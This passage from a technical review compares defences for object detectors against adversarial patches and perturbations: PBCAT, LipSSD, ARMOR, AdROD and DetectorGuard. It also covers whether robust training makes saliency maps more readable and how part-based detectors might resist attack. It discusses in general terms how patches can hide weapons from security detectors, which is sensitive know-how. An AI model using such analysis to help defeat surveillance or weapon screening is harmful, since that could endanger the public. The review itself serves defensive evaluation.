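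Under AdvPatch, PBCAT scored 58.0% on the FCOS detector, only 4.1 points more than the undefended detector's 53.9%. AdvOD, the earlier adversarial training method, scored 29.9%, which is worse than no defence, so PBCAT's 28.1-point lead over AdvOD overstates its protection against this patch. PBCAT helped much more against AdvTexture, raising the score from 0.0% to 55.1%. The paper gives no clean score for FCOS, so how much clean accuracy PBCAT loses is unknown.

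The researchers also ran Faster R-CNN on four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothing. They report that the undefended version often missed the people and that the PBCAT version detected them in most frames, but they give no count.

### LipSSD's limits on sensitivity

A developer can also make a detector less sensitive without showing it any attacks. A network *g* has a Lipschitz constant *K* if, for every image *x* and every change δ,

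‖*g*(*x* + δ) − *g*(*x*)‖ ≤ *K*‖δ‖

The output can then change by at most *K* times as much as the input. When layers follow one another, *K* is at most the product of their constants. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.2 could together amplify a change 38 times, but with a constant of 1 they cannot amplify it at all. In a classifier with *K* = 1, a perturbation of size 0.5 cannot reverse a lead of 1 between two labels.

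Lébé and colleagues rebuilt SSD along these lines and called the result LipSSD. Capping each layer's sensitivity alone would let useful signals fade as they pass through the network, so LipSSD uses convolution layers that roughly preserve a signal's size, and it sorts values where an ordinary network would set the negative ones to zero. However, the design does not come with a certificate of robustness. The part that predicts box coordinates has no limit on its sensitivity, because it is unclear how well a limited network can predict coordinates. Box matching and non-maximum suppression also make a proof difficult.

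On VOC2007, LipSSD scored 37.4% under TOG's hiding attack, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary SSD. On clean images, LipSSD scored 56.6% and the ordinary SSD scored 78.7%. SLipSSD, a less strictly limited version, scored 65.1% on clean images but only 19.5% under attack. Developers can choose other trade-offs by changing one setting in the class loss.

On KITTI, a collection of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, LipSSD lowered the clean score much less, from 79.8% to 76.8%, and raised the score under the hiding attack from 32.7% to 75.9%. But the attack was also much weaker than on VOC2007. Lébé and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1 on KITTI images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, which is about a seventh of a brightness step for each colour value if spread evenly. On VOC2007 images of 300 by 300 pixels, the budget of 3 allows about one and a half steps.

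Combining SLipSSD with multi-task adversarial training helped most against attacks not used in training. The combination scored 53.7% under a mislabelling attack with a budget of 5, compared with 38.4% for adversarial training alone. It did slightly worse against the two attacks used in training. LipSSD takes about twice as long to train as SSD but runs at the same speed.

### ARMOR when training images are few

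A drone or fixed camera may produce plenty of footage, but someone has to label the images for each site by hand. Wang and colleagues had 843 aerial images of a side street and used 780 to train a car detector and 63 to test it. When they tried adversarial training on so few images, it was unstable and gave bad results.

Their method, ARMOR, uses random patches instead of optimised ones. It starts with a detector that already recognises cars from above and trains it on the site's images. It then blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, puts a patch of random pixels on every car, and trains the detector further. A detector trained only on such images might learn that anything not black is a car, so a last phase mixes the original backgrounds back in. Without this phase, false alarms lowered average precision on clean images to 64%.

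ARMOR's average confidence for real cars was 0.62 under a patch optimised against the defended detector, compared with 0.14 for a detector that had only ordinary training on the same site. On clean images, ARMOR averaged 0.92 and the ordinary detector 0.96. With printed patches that were made without knowledge of the defence and placed on the roofs of real cars, ARMOR averaged 0.75 and the ordinary detector 0.38. However, when Wang and colleagues varied the optimised attack, its strongest version reduced ARMOR's average to 0.48, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.5.

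Average precision barely reflects this difference. Under the optimised patch, it was 97% for ARMOR and 95% for the ordinary detector, because cars with a confidence of 0.14 still ranked above nearly everything else in the image. A system with an alarm threshold of 0.5 would have missed most of those cars. Buyers should therefore ask for recall under attack at the threshold their system will use.

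### AdROD's changing detectors

An attacker needs a fixed target to optimise a patch. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes that target by generating ten new detectors for every video frame. A small network turns random noise into adjustments to the weights of a standard YOLO detector. The same noise determines how AdROD shuffles the pixels within small blocks of the image before each detector processes it. Wu and colleagues trained the system on clean images only.

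A patch that hides an object from one of these detectors may not hide it from the others, so an object that only some of them find can be a sign of an attack. AdROD keeps the least certain of these detections and combines them with the standard detector's output.

The study counts an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or locates it badly. Patches on stop signs succeeded 72.8% of the time against the standard detector and 19.5% of the time against AdROD. An attacker who knew everything except the random noise succeeded against AdROD at most 25.7% of the time. Clean AP50 on COCO fell from 56.2% to 54.1%. AdROD did less well in a vehicle test run by a third party, where one patch succeeded in 31% of frames, down from 76%.

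Running ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one, and the ten ran at 5.4 frames per second on a small onboard computer. That is enough for a camera that needs two or three frames per second, but not if the same computer handles several cameras. Another mode uses less computation by running the extra detectors only after a tracked object vanishes abruptly, so it cannot help with an object that the standard detector never found.

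The table gives the main results, in AP50 unless noted. Each pair gives the detector's score without the defence, then with it. The rows use different images, attacks and budgets, so the methods cannot be ranked from them.

| Defence and detector | Test images | Attack | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task training, SSD, Zhang and Wang | VOC2007 | DAG, up to 8 brightness steps | 72.1% → 48.0% | 0.3% → 28.5% |
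| PBCAT, Faster R-CNN, Li and colleagues | Inria photographs of people | AdvPatch | 96.2% → 95.4% | 37.3% → 77.6% |
| PBCAT, Faster R-CNN, Li and colleagues | Computer-generated people in real scenes | AdvTexture clothing | 86.4% → 92.5% | 0.2% → 60.2% |
| PBCAT, FCOS, Li and colleagues | Inria photographs of people | AdvPatch | Not reported | 53.9% → 58.0% |
| LipSSD, Lébé and colleagues | VOC2007 | TOG hiding attack, L2 budget 3 | 78.7% → 56.6% | 2.2% → 37.4% |
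| LipSSD, Lébé and colleagues | KITTI street scenes | TOG hiding attack, L2 budget 1 | 79.8% → 76.8% | 32.7% → 75.9% |
| ARMOR, YOLOv3, Wang and colleagues | 63 aerial images | Roof patch optimised against the defence | Confidence 0.96 → 0.92 | Confidence 0.14 → 0.62 |
| AdROD, YOLO, Wu and colleagues | COCO | Stop-sign patch made for the standard detector | 56.2% → 54.1% | Successful attacks 72.8% → 19.5% |

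### Why protection may not carry over

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that the inner maximisation can reach. If that search allows each pixel to change by up to 4 brightness steps, training never turns a black pixel white. A patch can turn thousands of black pixels white and leave the rest of the image unchanged. A detector can therefore learn to resist one of these attacks without learning to resist the other.

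Limits on sensitivity have a similar gap. If a patch of 50 by 50 pixels changes every colour value it covers by half the brightness range, its L2 size is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43. Lébé and colleagues used budgets of only 1 to 5 in their main tests. Even with *K* = 1, the network's output could change by as much as 43, so the limit gives almost no assurance against such a patch.

Protection may not carry over from one kind of object to another. As a comparison for AdROD, Wu and colleagues trained a detector on attacked stop signs. This cut the success rate of the stop-sign patch from 72.8% to 19.0%, but square patches on people succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 58.7% against the standard detector. The training gave some protection to other objects, with the success rate of one patch on cars falling from 91.3% to 61.4%. A detector trained to resist patches on rifles might still be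 easy to fool with patches on pistols, and only a test with pistols would show this.

Adversarial training that protects one detector may not protect another. AdvOD, which trains on whole-image perturbations, made Faster R-CNN more robust to adversarial clothing patterns. The same training left DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, with an AP50 of 0.0% under AdvTexture and 0.1% under AdvCaT, no better than ordinary training. PBCAT raised these scores to 16.8% and 56.8%.

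### A proof against hiding by one patch

The evidence for all the defences so far comes only from tests. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) offers a proof of robustness for some objects. Its system runs an ordinary detector alongside a module that predicts only where objects are likely to be. If the module finds an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an attack alert. Otherwise it outputs the detector's boxes.

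The proof depends on the small receptive fields of the module's features. Along one side of the image, a patch *p* pixels wide can affect at most

⌈(*p* + *r* − 1) / *s*⌉

features, where *r* is the width of the receptive field, *s* is the distance between neighbouring fields, and the brackets mean rounding up. With a patch of 32 pixels, receptive fields of 33 and a spacing of 8, that is 8 features along each side, or 64 in all. An image 416 pixels wide and high has about 2,700 features, so the patch can reach only about 2% of them. With receptive fields 400 pixels wide, it could reach every one.

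The module then has to combine its features so that a small number of corrupted ones cannot decide the result. One way is majority voting. If 300 of the 400 features around a dog indicate an object and the patch can reverse 64 of them, at least 236 still indicate an object, which is a majority whatever the attacker prints on the patch. Xiang and Mittal work with several such rules, including ones that mask suspicious features or limit each feature's influence.

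For every object that passes this analysis, the system is guaranteed to either detect part of the object or raise an alert. The guarantee holds for any pattern on the patch and any permitted position, on the object or far from it, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. Performance on clean images falls by less than 1%, although the robust classifiers used to build the module can lose more than 20% of their accuracy on ImageNet. If the module misses an object that the ordinary detector found, the system keeps the detector's box.

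The proof leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only certified objects, so a buyer needs to know what share of objects that is, for the patch size the buyer expects.
- It assumes a single patch of limited size. Two patches, a whole patterned garment or a perturbation of the entire image fall outside it.
- It deals with hiding, so an attacker may still be able to turn a pistol into a phone or make the detector report objects that are not there.
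- It counts a box over any part of the object as a detection.
- It does not guarantee that anyone will act on the alert.

In alarm-only review, the alert would still bring the image to the operator.

Other certified defences have proved slow. ObjectSeeker, which runs a detector many times with different parts of the image masked, took 96.6 times as long as a single YOLO detector in tests by Wu and colleagues. According to Wang and colleagues, randomised smoothing, which combines the results from many noisy copies of an image, can need thousands of runs per frame. Its proofs also cover small changes to the whole image rather than patches.

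### What a loss of clean accuracy costs

The loss of clean accuracy ranged from almost nothing to a third, and was smallest for detectors with few classes to tell apart. PBCAT lost 0.8 points on photographs of people. LipSSD lost 0.3 points on images of runways, 3.0 on the three classes in KITTI, and 22.1 on the twenty classes of VOC2007. A gun detector with one or two classes might therefore lose little, but these studies also differ in their images and budgets, and none of them measured the loss for weapons. Li and colleagues consider it an open question whether resistance to physical attacks has to reduce clean accuracy at all.

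Tests on clean images may also understate how much this training reduces a detector's performance. When Wang and colleagues filmed moving toy cars to imitate motion blur, ARMOR's average confidence without an attack was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary detector. ARMOR had learned to rely on the appearance of the cars themselves, which blur changes. Confidence might drop similarly when a surveillance camera films people running.

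Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how many threats involve an attack on the detector. In the earlier invented example, a defence raised the chance of an alarm during a hiding attack from 0.2 to 0.6. Suppose that it also lowers the chance for an ordinary threat from 0.9 to 0.8. If *q* is the share of threats that use the attack, alarm-only review gains from the defence when

0.4 × *q* > 0.1 × (1 − *q*),

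which means when *q* is above 20%. If the defence lowered the chance for ordinary threats by only 0.01, it would pay off once *q* exceeded about 2.4%. Few people who bring a gun into a school are likely to have optimised a patch first, so a school has good reason to refuse a defence that loses ten points. An army whose opponent paints its trucks to confuse drones might accept it. The calculation ignores false alarms, which can also increase when clean accuracy falls.

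The defence can also change the share *q*. Attackers have little reason to use a patch that no longer works, so a defence may be worthwhile even if operators hardly ever see an attack.

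## Whether robust models are easier to interpret

Adversarial training can change a model's explanations as well as its resistance to attack. In an ordinary image classifier, a saliency map showing the gradient of the chosen label's score usually looks like scattered noise. When developers train the same network on attacked images, the map often shows the object's outline. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier researchers who called this an "unexpected benefit" of robustness.

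The evidence that robust models are easier to interpret comes from image classifiers and from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If the same is true of security detectors, making them more robust would also improve their explanations. But much of the evidence concerns how clear the explanation maps look. A clear map may still misrepresent what the model used, and even a faithful one may not help an operator decide.

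### When robustness and alignment are the same

Consider a classifier that multiplies each pixel of an image x by a weight, adds up the results to get a score x·w, and chooses between two labels by the sign of the score. Its gradient is w for every image. To change the label, an attacker has to move x to the decision boundary, where the score is zero. The shortest route runs parallel to w, and each unit of distance along it changes the score by ‖w‖, so the distance to the boundary is

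ρ(x) = |x·w| / ‖w‖

Etmann and colleagues use the same expression to define alignment, a measure of how closely the saliency map resembles the image. Robustness and alignment are therefore equal in this simple classifier. For a given image x, both are largest when w points in the same direction as x.

For a two-pixel image x = (3, 4), a linear classifier with w = (1, 0) gives a score of 3, and the image is a distance of 3 from the boundary. The gradient is nonzero only at the first pixel. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the distance is also 5. No other w gives a larger distance, because the image has a length of 5. The most robust classifier for this image therefore has a gradient that is a scaled copy of the image. A real classifier has to use the same w for every image, so its gradient cannot be a scaled copy of each one.

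Alignment is only a rough stand-in for interpretability because it depends on how software stores the image. If a program reverses dark and bright on a scale from 0 to 10, the image (3, 4) becomes (7, 6). A classifier that makes the same decisions now has the gradient (−0.6, −0.8) and a constant of 14. Its score is still 5 and the boundary is still 5 away, but the alignment is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 6 = 9, even though the classifier is no more robust or easier to understand. Anyone comparing alignment across X-ray systems would have to check that they encode images the same way.

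### Why the link weakens in neural networks

Adding a constant to a linear score can make the distance to the decision boundary differ from the alignment. If the score is x·w + b, the distance is |x·w + b| / ‖w‖, but the gradient does not depend on b, so the alignment stays the same. With x = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the alignment is 3 for any b, while the distance is 7 when b = 4 and 1 when b = −2.

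Many neural networks are piecewise linear, so close to any one image they behave like a linear classifier with a constant. Both the gradient and the constant change from one region of possible images to the next. Having more than two labels loosens the link further. An attacker only has to raise the runner-up above the winner, so the distance depends on the difference between two labels' gradients, but a saliency map normally shows only the winner's. Etmann and colleagues derive an upper limit on an estimate of the distance:

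estimated distance ≤ alignment + mismatch between the two gradients + effect of the constants

A network can be robust without being well aligned when the last two terms are large. Because this is only an upper limit, a well-aligned network can also lack robustness.

Researchers tested the link between robustness and alignment using networks made robust by penalising large gradients of the loss rather than by adversarial training. They trained 16 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a larger one on ImageNet photographs with penalties of various strengths. They then attacked 1,000 images per network. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

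For individual images, the link between robustness and map alignment depended on the network. In a digit network, the images furthest from the decision boundary also had the best-aligned maps. In an ImageNet network, distance from the boundary and alignment showed no visible correlation, so a well-aligned map did not indicate that a particular photograph was hard to attack. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to ImageNet being a harder task, which needs a much less linear network.

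### Why the maps look natural, and why they become sparse

A second explanation is that attacks on adversarially trained networks produce images that stay closer to real ones. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, attacked networks trained on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They passed each attacked image through a generative model trained on real images and measured how much the model changed it. The model changed the images less when the attacked network had been adversarially trained, and less still when that training had used stronger attacks.

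The gradient points in the same direction as the attacker's change to the image, so if that change looks natural, the gradient will too. Kim and colleagues suggest that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts towards directions in which real images vary little, which lets an attacker cross it with patterns that no real image contains. In their view, adversarial training would remove this tilt. They tested this idea only on artificial two-dimensional data.

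Neither explanation accounts for the sparsity of many robust networks' saliency maps, in which a few pixels have large values and most are near zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) attributes this sparsity to the way the attacker's budget limits changes to each pixel.

The linear classifier shows the mechanism. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the worst change shifts the score by

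ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Training against this attacker penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to push many weights to zero. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖. Penalising ‖w‖ shrinks the weights but does not tend to make them exactly zero.

In the two-pixel example, the per-pixel change needed to reach the boundary is |x·w| / (|w₁| + |w₂|). This is 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6, for the gradient (0.6, 0.8), which is proportional to the image, and 4 for the gradient (0, 1). A model with the second gradient is more robust against this attacker, although the gradient shows only the brighter pixel and its alignment is 4 instead of 5. The threat model may therefore affect whether robust training produces a map of the whole object or a few bright points.

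Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two labels, trained with a close relative of adversarial training. The result holds in the limit where the training set and the network grow while the perturbation budget shrinks. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training with larger per-pixel budgets also gave sparser gradients. Training with an L2 budget did not increase sparsity on the measure they used for that comparison.

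### Which explanation methods benefit

Researchers rarely explain a classifier with the plain gradient alone, so the benefit of robust training matters less if other methods already give clear maps. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared nine explanation methods on twelve ImageNet networks. Five networks were trained normally, five had the same architectures but were trained adversarially, and two were trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. For each normally trained network and its robust counterpart, the test used 2,000 images that both classified correctly.

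One measure, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel of a map lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Another checks whether a box drawn from the map overlaps the hand-drawn one by more than half. On both measures, adversarial training significantly improved the three methods based on pixel gradients. It made no significant difference to Grad-CAM and its predecessor CAM, or to methods that hide parts of the image, such as RISE. Grad-CAM and RISE were among the three best methods on every measure when scores were averaged over the five ordinary and five robust networks.

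Robustness alone did not predict the quality of the maps either. Nourelahi and colleagues found that training on the mixture gave no better explanations, although one network trained this way was 73.6% accurate under the study's attack, compared with 36.1% for the same architecture trained only on attacked images.

The results for CLIP follow a similar pattern. In *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained model's image encoder for two more passes through ImageNet, so that its representation of an attacked image would stay close to that of the original. They chose the penalty on the perturbation to encourage sparse gradients.

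They played the pointing game with 12,419 images whose objects people had outlined:

| Explanation method | Original CLIP | After adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 25.8% | 71.2% |
| Grad-CAM | 51.0% | 74.0% |
| Grad-ECLIP, designed for CLIP | 86.6% | 87.4% |

The weakest method gained 45 points, while the strongest gained less than one. The original CLIP with Grad-ECLIP also did better than the fine-tuned CLIP with a plain gradient, so a developer who only wanted the map to fall on the object would gain more by changing the explanation method than by fine-tuning the model. Grad-CAM did not always improve this much. When Gong and colleagues trained a new classification layer on top of CLIP's encoder, Grad-CAM's score rose only from 33.3% to 33.6%.

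### Whether clearer maps are more faithful

A map scores well in the pointing game when it lands on the object, even if the model relied on the background. Kim and colleagues warn that sharpness is a poor test of an explanation. Two older methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, produce sharp pictures, but other researchers proved that these pictures partly reconstruct the input image and have little to do with the model's decision.

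Kim and colleagues therefore tested the gradients by blanking out between 10% and 90% of the pixels in every CIFAR-10 image, starting with those the gradient ranked as most important. They then trained new networks on the altered images and measured how much accuracy fell. In a second version, they removed the least important pixels first, so a good ranking should preserve accuracy. They also subtracted the result for a random ranking.

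Training against stronger attacks was associated with better scores in both versions of the test. The one exception was the plain gradient of networks trained with an L2 budget, in the version that removed the least important pixels. These scores are better evidence than the appearance of the maps, but the test measures what a newly trained network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used.

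Gong and colleagues also retrained networks after removing pixels. Accuracy fell faster when the adversarially fine-tuned CLIP had ranked the pixels, both on ImageNet classes and on two datasets outside its fine-tuning data.

Tests without retraining are harder to interpret, because adversarial training makes networks less confident. In the benchmark by Nourelahi and colleagues, one ordinary network had an average confidence of 0.89 and its robust counterpart 0.56. If both have equally good maps and confidence falls in a straight line to zero as pixels are removed, the area under the line is 0.445 for the ordinary network and 0.28 for the robust one. The robust network then scores better on a deletion test, where a smaller area is better, and the ordinary network scores better on an insertion test, where a larger area is better. Nourelahi and colleagues found this split for all groups of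 methods, and a strong correlation between the scores and the networks' confidence, so a vendor could make either model look better by choosing which test to cite.

### The fracture study

Researchers can use medical X-rays to check maps against a specialist's judgement. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2025) adapted six ImageNet classifiers to decide whether an X-ray shows a broken bone. Five were robust models from a public ranking and one was an ordinary network. They froze each network and retrained only its last layer on 9,246 X-rays, so the features came from photographs. They attacked the classifiers with a budget of 4/255.

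Specialists marked the points they considered critical to the diagnosis on each of 69 X-rays of fractures. The researchers then counted how many of these points fell within the top 15% of each saliency map. A random map would cover about 15% of them. Integrated Gradients, one of the two methods in the table, averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Points covered, plain gradient (%) | Points covered, Integrated Gradients (%) |
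|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | 99.2 | 87.0 | 62.7 | 57.4 |
| Swin | 97.6 | 82.2 | 59.1 | 53.3 |
| NIG | 97.6 | 79.5 | 48.0 | 45.7 |
| Revisiting | 99.0 | 78.9 | 60.9 | 52.4 |
| Light | 98.6 | 69.4 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary network | 93.5 | 0.0 | 25.8 | 10.6 |

All the robust networks covered more of the marked points than the ordinary one, whose Integrated Gradients map did worse than chance. This is encouraging for baggage screening because it shows that features learned from photographs can produce sensible maps on a very different kind of image.

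The comparison doesn't show that robustness caused the difference in coverage, because the networks also had different architectures and the ordinary one was the least accurate on clean X-rays. Among the robust networks, coverage did not follow robustness closely. Revisiting had higher coverage than NIG with both methods, despite being slightly less robust. The paper is also inconsistent about who marked the images, mentioning one orthopaedic surgeon, a radiologist and two surgeons in different places.

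Coverage also measures how well an explanation agrees with the specialist, not how faithfully it shows what the network used. If the ordinary network based its decisions on something other than the fracture, its low coverage correctly reflected that.

### Training a network to have readable gradients

If robustness makes gradients readable, training a network to have readable gradients might also make it robust. Noack, Ahern and colleagues tested this in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) by adding two terms to the training loss. One rewarded the network when its gradient pointed in the same direction as a target map, and the other penalised large gradients. To make the best targets, the researchers took gradients from an adversarially trained network, averaged them over 50 noisy copies of each image and removed small values.

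The method needs a network that is already robust, so Noack and colleagues present it as an experiment, not a practical defence. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The attacker had full access to each network and could change each pixel by at most the budget.

| Training | Clean images (%) | Attack, 4/255 (%) | Attack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Small gradients only | 85.4 | 32.3 | 2.5 |
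| Targets from an ordinary network | 84.4 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
| Scrambled targets from a robust network | 85.7 | 29.2 | 1.9 |
| Targets from a robust network | 85.7 | 46.6 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training | 90.3 | 59.4 | 25.4 |

Much of the improvement came from making the gradients small, since even scrambled maps raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 0.7% to 29.2%. The content of the robust network's maps added another 17 points. As the researchers scrambled more of the target pixels on MNIST, from 10% up to 100%, accuracy under attack fell even though the gradients became smaller. Gradient size alone therefore cannot explain the effect.

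Adversarial training still did better in most tests. The clearest exception was the strongest attack on MNIST, where the best network with target maps reached 11.5% and the best adversarially trained network reached 10.9%.

Noack and colleagues conclude that the interpretability of gradients is a crucial factor in robustness, but their controls support a narrower claim, that the benefit depends on copying a robust network's maps. Maps from an ordinary network were no more useful than scrambled ones, even after averaging and filtering. The robust network's gradients may pass on information about how to resist attacks whether or not a person can interpret them. Target maps drawn by people would show whether interpretability itself matters, but the experiment did not include any.

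### Explanations that move while the prediction stays the same

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi reported in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026) that adversarial training makes explanations more stable in some respects and less stable in others. They trained ordinary and robust classifiers on pictures of clothing, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), and compared the classifiers' gradient maps on 1,000 test images from each dataset.

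The robust networks' maps were sparser. For plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the Gini index rose from 0.49 to 0.68. The index is near 0 when importance is spread evenly and near 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of it. The maps also changed less when the researchers added random noise that left the prediction the same.

Relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the model's scores, gave the opposite result. Lower values are better, but adversarial training raised the plain gradient's value from 11.03 to 13.12 on the clothing pictures, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette. Integrated Gradients also got worse on all three datasets. The map could change noticeably while the label stayed the same and the scores barely changed.

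The two findings are compatible because the second measure is a ratio. Suppose noise changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its scores by 10%, a ratio of 2. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by 9% and its scores by 3%, its ratio is 3 even though its map changed less. The robust network's worse ratio may therefore be partly due to its steadier scores. An operator could still be confused if the heat map over a suspected gun shifted from frame to frame while the box and its score stayed the same.

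Bhusal and colleagues link these shifts to how sharply the gradient varies around an image. To reduce them, they add a small block near the start of the network during adversarial training. The block blurs the feature maps, mixes their channels and adds the result to the original maps, which reduces abrupt local changes.

The blur helped, lowering the plain gradient's ratio from 13.12 to 11.77 on the clothing pictures but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. In all six combinations of collection and explanation method, the ratio remained higher than with ordinary training. Other kinds of blur did better on ImageNette, where a simple average lowered the ratio to 2.52, below the ordinary network's 2.74. But on the clothing pictures with Integrated Gradients, the same average did worse than no blur.

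Bhusal and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much accuracy fell when they removed important pixels. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, adversarial training improved this score or left it unchanged. On the clothing pictures, adversarial training slightly lowered the score, and blurring lowered it further for Integrated Gradients, from 0.31 to 0.28.

### What people thought of the maps

The same researchers asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps for 20 images. For each image, the students saw maps from three networks without knowing which network produced which map. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation was sufficient and whether it made them trust the classification.

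| Training | Sufficient | Trust | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blurring | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

People clearly preferred the robust networks' maps. Many described the adversarially trained network's maps as sharper but incomplete, which fits the finding that such maps concentrate on few pixels. Blurring improved the sufficiency rating much more than the trust rating.

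The study did not test whether students could tell a correct classification from a wrong one. The specialists in the fracture study also looked at maps for ten X-rays and confirmed that the more robust models focused more on the fracture, but nobody measured whether the maps changed a diagnosis. None of these experiments shows that robust training helps an operator make better decisions.

### What the clearer maps cost

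In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Kim and colleagues, the networks with the best gradient scores were generally the least accurate on clean images. The trade-off was nearly continuous, so training against a stronger attack to get better gradients usually lowered accuracy. In the benchmark by Nourelahi and colleagues, adversarial training also lowered one architecture's ImageNet accuracy, from 76.2% to 56.3%. On ImageNette, Bhusal and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 96.3% to 70.8%, and to 66.6% with blurring.

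Adversarial training with a smaller perturbation budget can reduce the loss of accuracy. Lunk and colleagues found that networks trained with a small budget were about as accurate as ordinary ones but had noticeably sparser gradients.

CLIP shows how an average can hide the loss that matters to a particular user. Gong and colleagues tested a larger version of the model on collections that it had not seen during fine-tuning:

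| Fine-tuning budget | ImageNet | Average of the other collections | EuroSAT satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 73.0% | 62.7% |
| 1/255 | 75.9% | 70.1% | 31.6% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 67.1% | 24.7% |
| 4/255 | 70.9% | 61.0% | 18.6% |

The smallest budget lowered accuracy by three points on average but halved it on satellite images. The model was fine-tuned only on ImageNet photographs, and Gong and colleagues suggest that using more varied images would reduce the loss. Anyone adapting such a model to aerial surveillance should measure its accuracy on aerial images before adopting it for its clearer maps.

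### Whether the link holds for object detectors

None of these eight studies tested an object detector, though other researchers may have done so. Results from classifiers are not enough to assume that a robust gun detector's alarms will be easier to explain than those of an ordinary one.

Robust training may have a smaller benefit for detectors. D-RISE developed from RISE, and ODAM works much like Grad-CAM. In the benchmark by Nourelahi and colleagues, robust training did not significantly improve how well RISE or Grad-CAM located objects. If detectors behave similarly, robust training would mainly improve plain pixel gradients, which a developer might not show to operators anyway.

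Researchers could test this directly by training the same detector with and without a defence such as PBCAT, then comparing the D-RISE and ODAM maps for objects that both versions detect. To check whether the maps are faithful, they could plant a known flaw in both versions, like the dots beside the fire hydrants, and see which version's maps reveal it more reliably. They would also have to measure how strongly each version relies on the dots, since the maps for a robust detector that had learned to ignore them should not highlight them.

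## Detectors that reason through parts, prototypes and concepts

Developers can design a detector to give readable reasons instead of relying on robust training to produce them. Such a detector computes its labels from things a person recognises, such as the parts of an object, its similarity to stored examples called prototypes, or named concepts. If the label "pistol" depends on finding a barrel, a grip and a trigger guard, an attacker may have to fool the detector about several of these parts, and an operator can check each one against the image.

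Almost all the attack results in this section come from image classifiers. PIEDet and ProtoP-OD build prototypes into object detectors, but their evaluations cover accuracy and explanations, not resistance to attack.

### How many parts an attacker has to falsify

Whether a parts requirement hinders an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. Suppose a detector looks for four parts of a pistol and raises an alarm if it finds at least *k* of them. An attacker has to suppress 5 − *k* parts to hide a real pistol, or fake *k* parts to trigger a false alarm. The table assumes that the attacker succeeds with each part half the time, independently of the others.

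| Parts needed for an alarm (*k*) | Chance of hiding a pistol | Chance of inventing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 94% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |

A strict rule, which reports a pistol only when every part is found, makes it hard for an attacker to cause a false detection. However, the attacker can easily hide a real pistol by disrupting a single part. A security detector that must not miss weapons therefore needs a more lenient rule, which produces more false alarms.

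Assuming that the parts fail independently also favors the defender. The part scores usually come from one backbone, so a perturbation that disturbs its features can corrupt every score at once. If all four parts always failed together, the attacker would succeed half the time under any rule.

### Classifying from segmented parts

*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* describes a model in which a segmentation network assigns pixels to object parts and a tiny classifier then names the object from the segmentation. The two are trained together. On all three datasets, the model was more accurate and more robust than ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. At equal robustness, its clean accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher. It also depended less on texture.

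Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, used rules written by people for the second stage. Their classifier, ROCK, works as follows:

1. A segmentation network estimates how likely each part is at every position on a 28 by 28 grid.
2. For each class, ROCK keeps the largest connected patch of each part and discards stray fragments.
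3. It checks which parts touch. A bird's torso, for instance, should join its head.
4. It scores each class by the links it finds, and the class with the highest score wins.

The score is a weighted average over a class's links:

score = Σ (*N* × *P*) / Σ *N*

Here *N* is the number of times a link occurs in the training images. *P* is the network's total confidence in the two linked parts, or zero if they do not touch. Suppose a pistol's barrel joins its frame in 90 training images and the frame joins a magazine in 30. If *P* is 80 for the first link and 40 for the second, the score is (90 × 80 + 30 × 40) / 120 = 70. The score falls to 60 if the magazine link is broken and to 10 if the barrel link is broken. An attacker may therefore need to break only the most common link.

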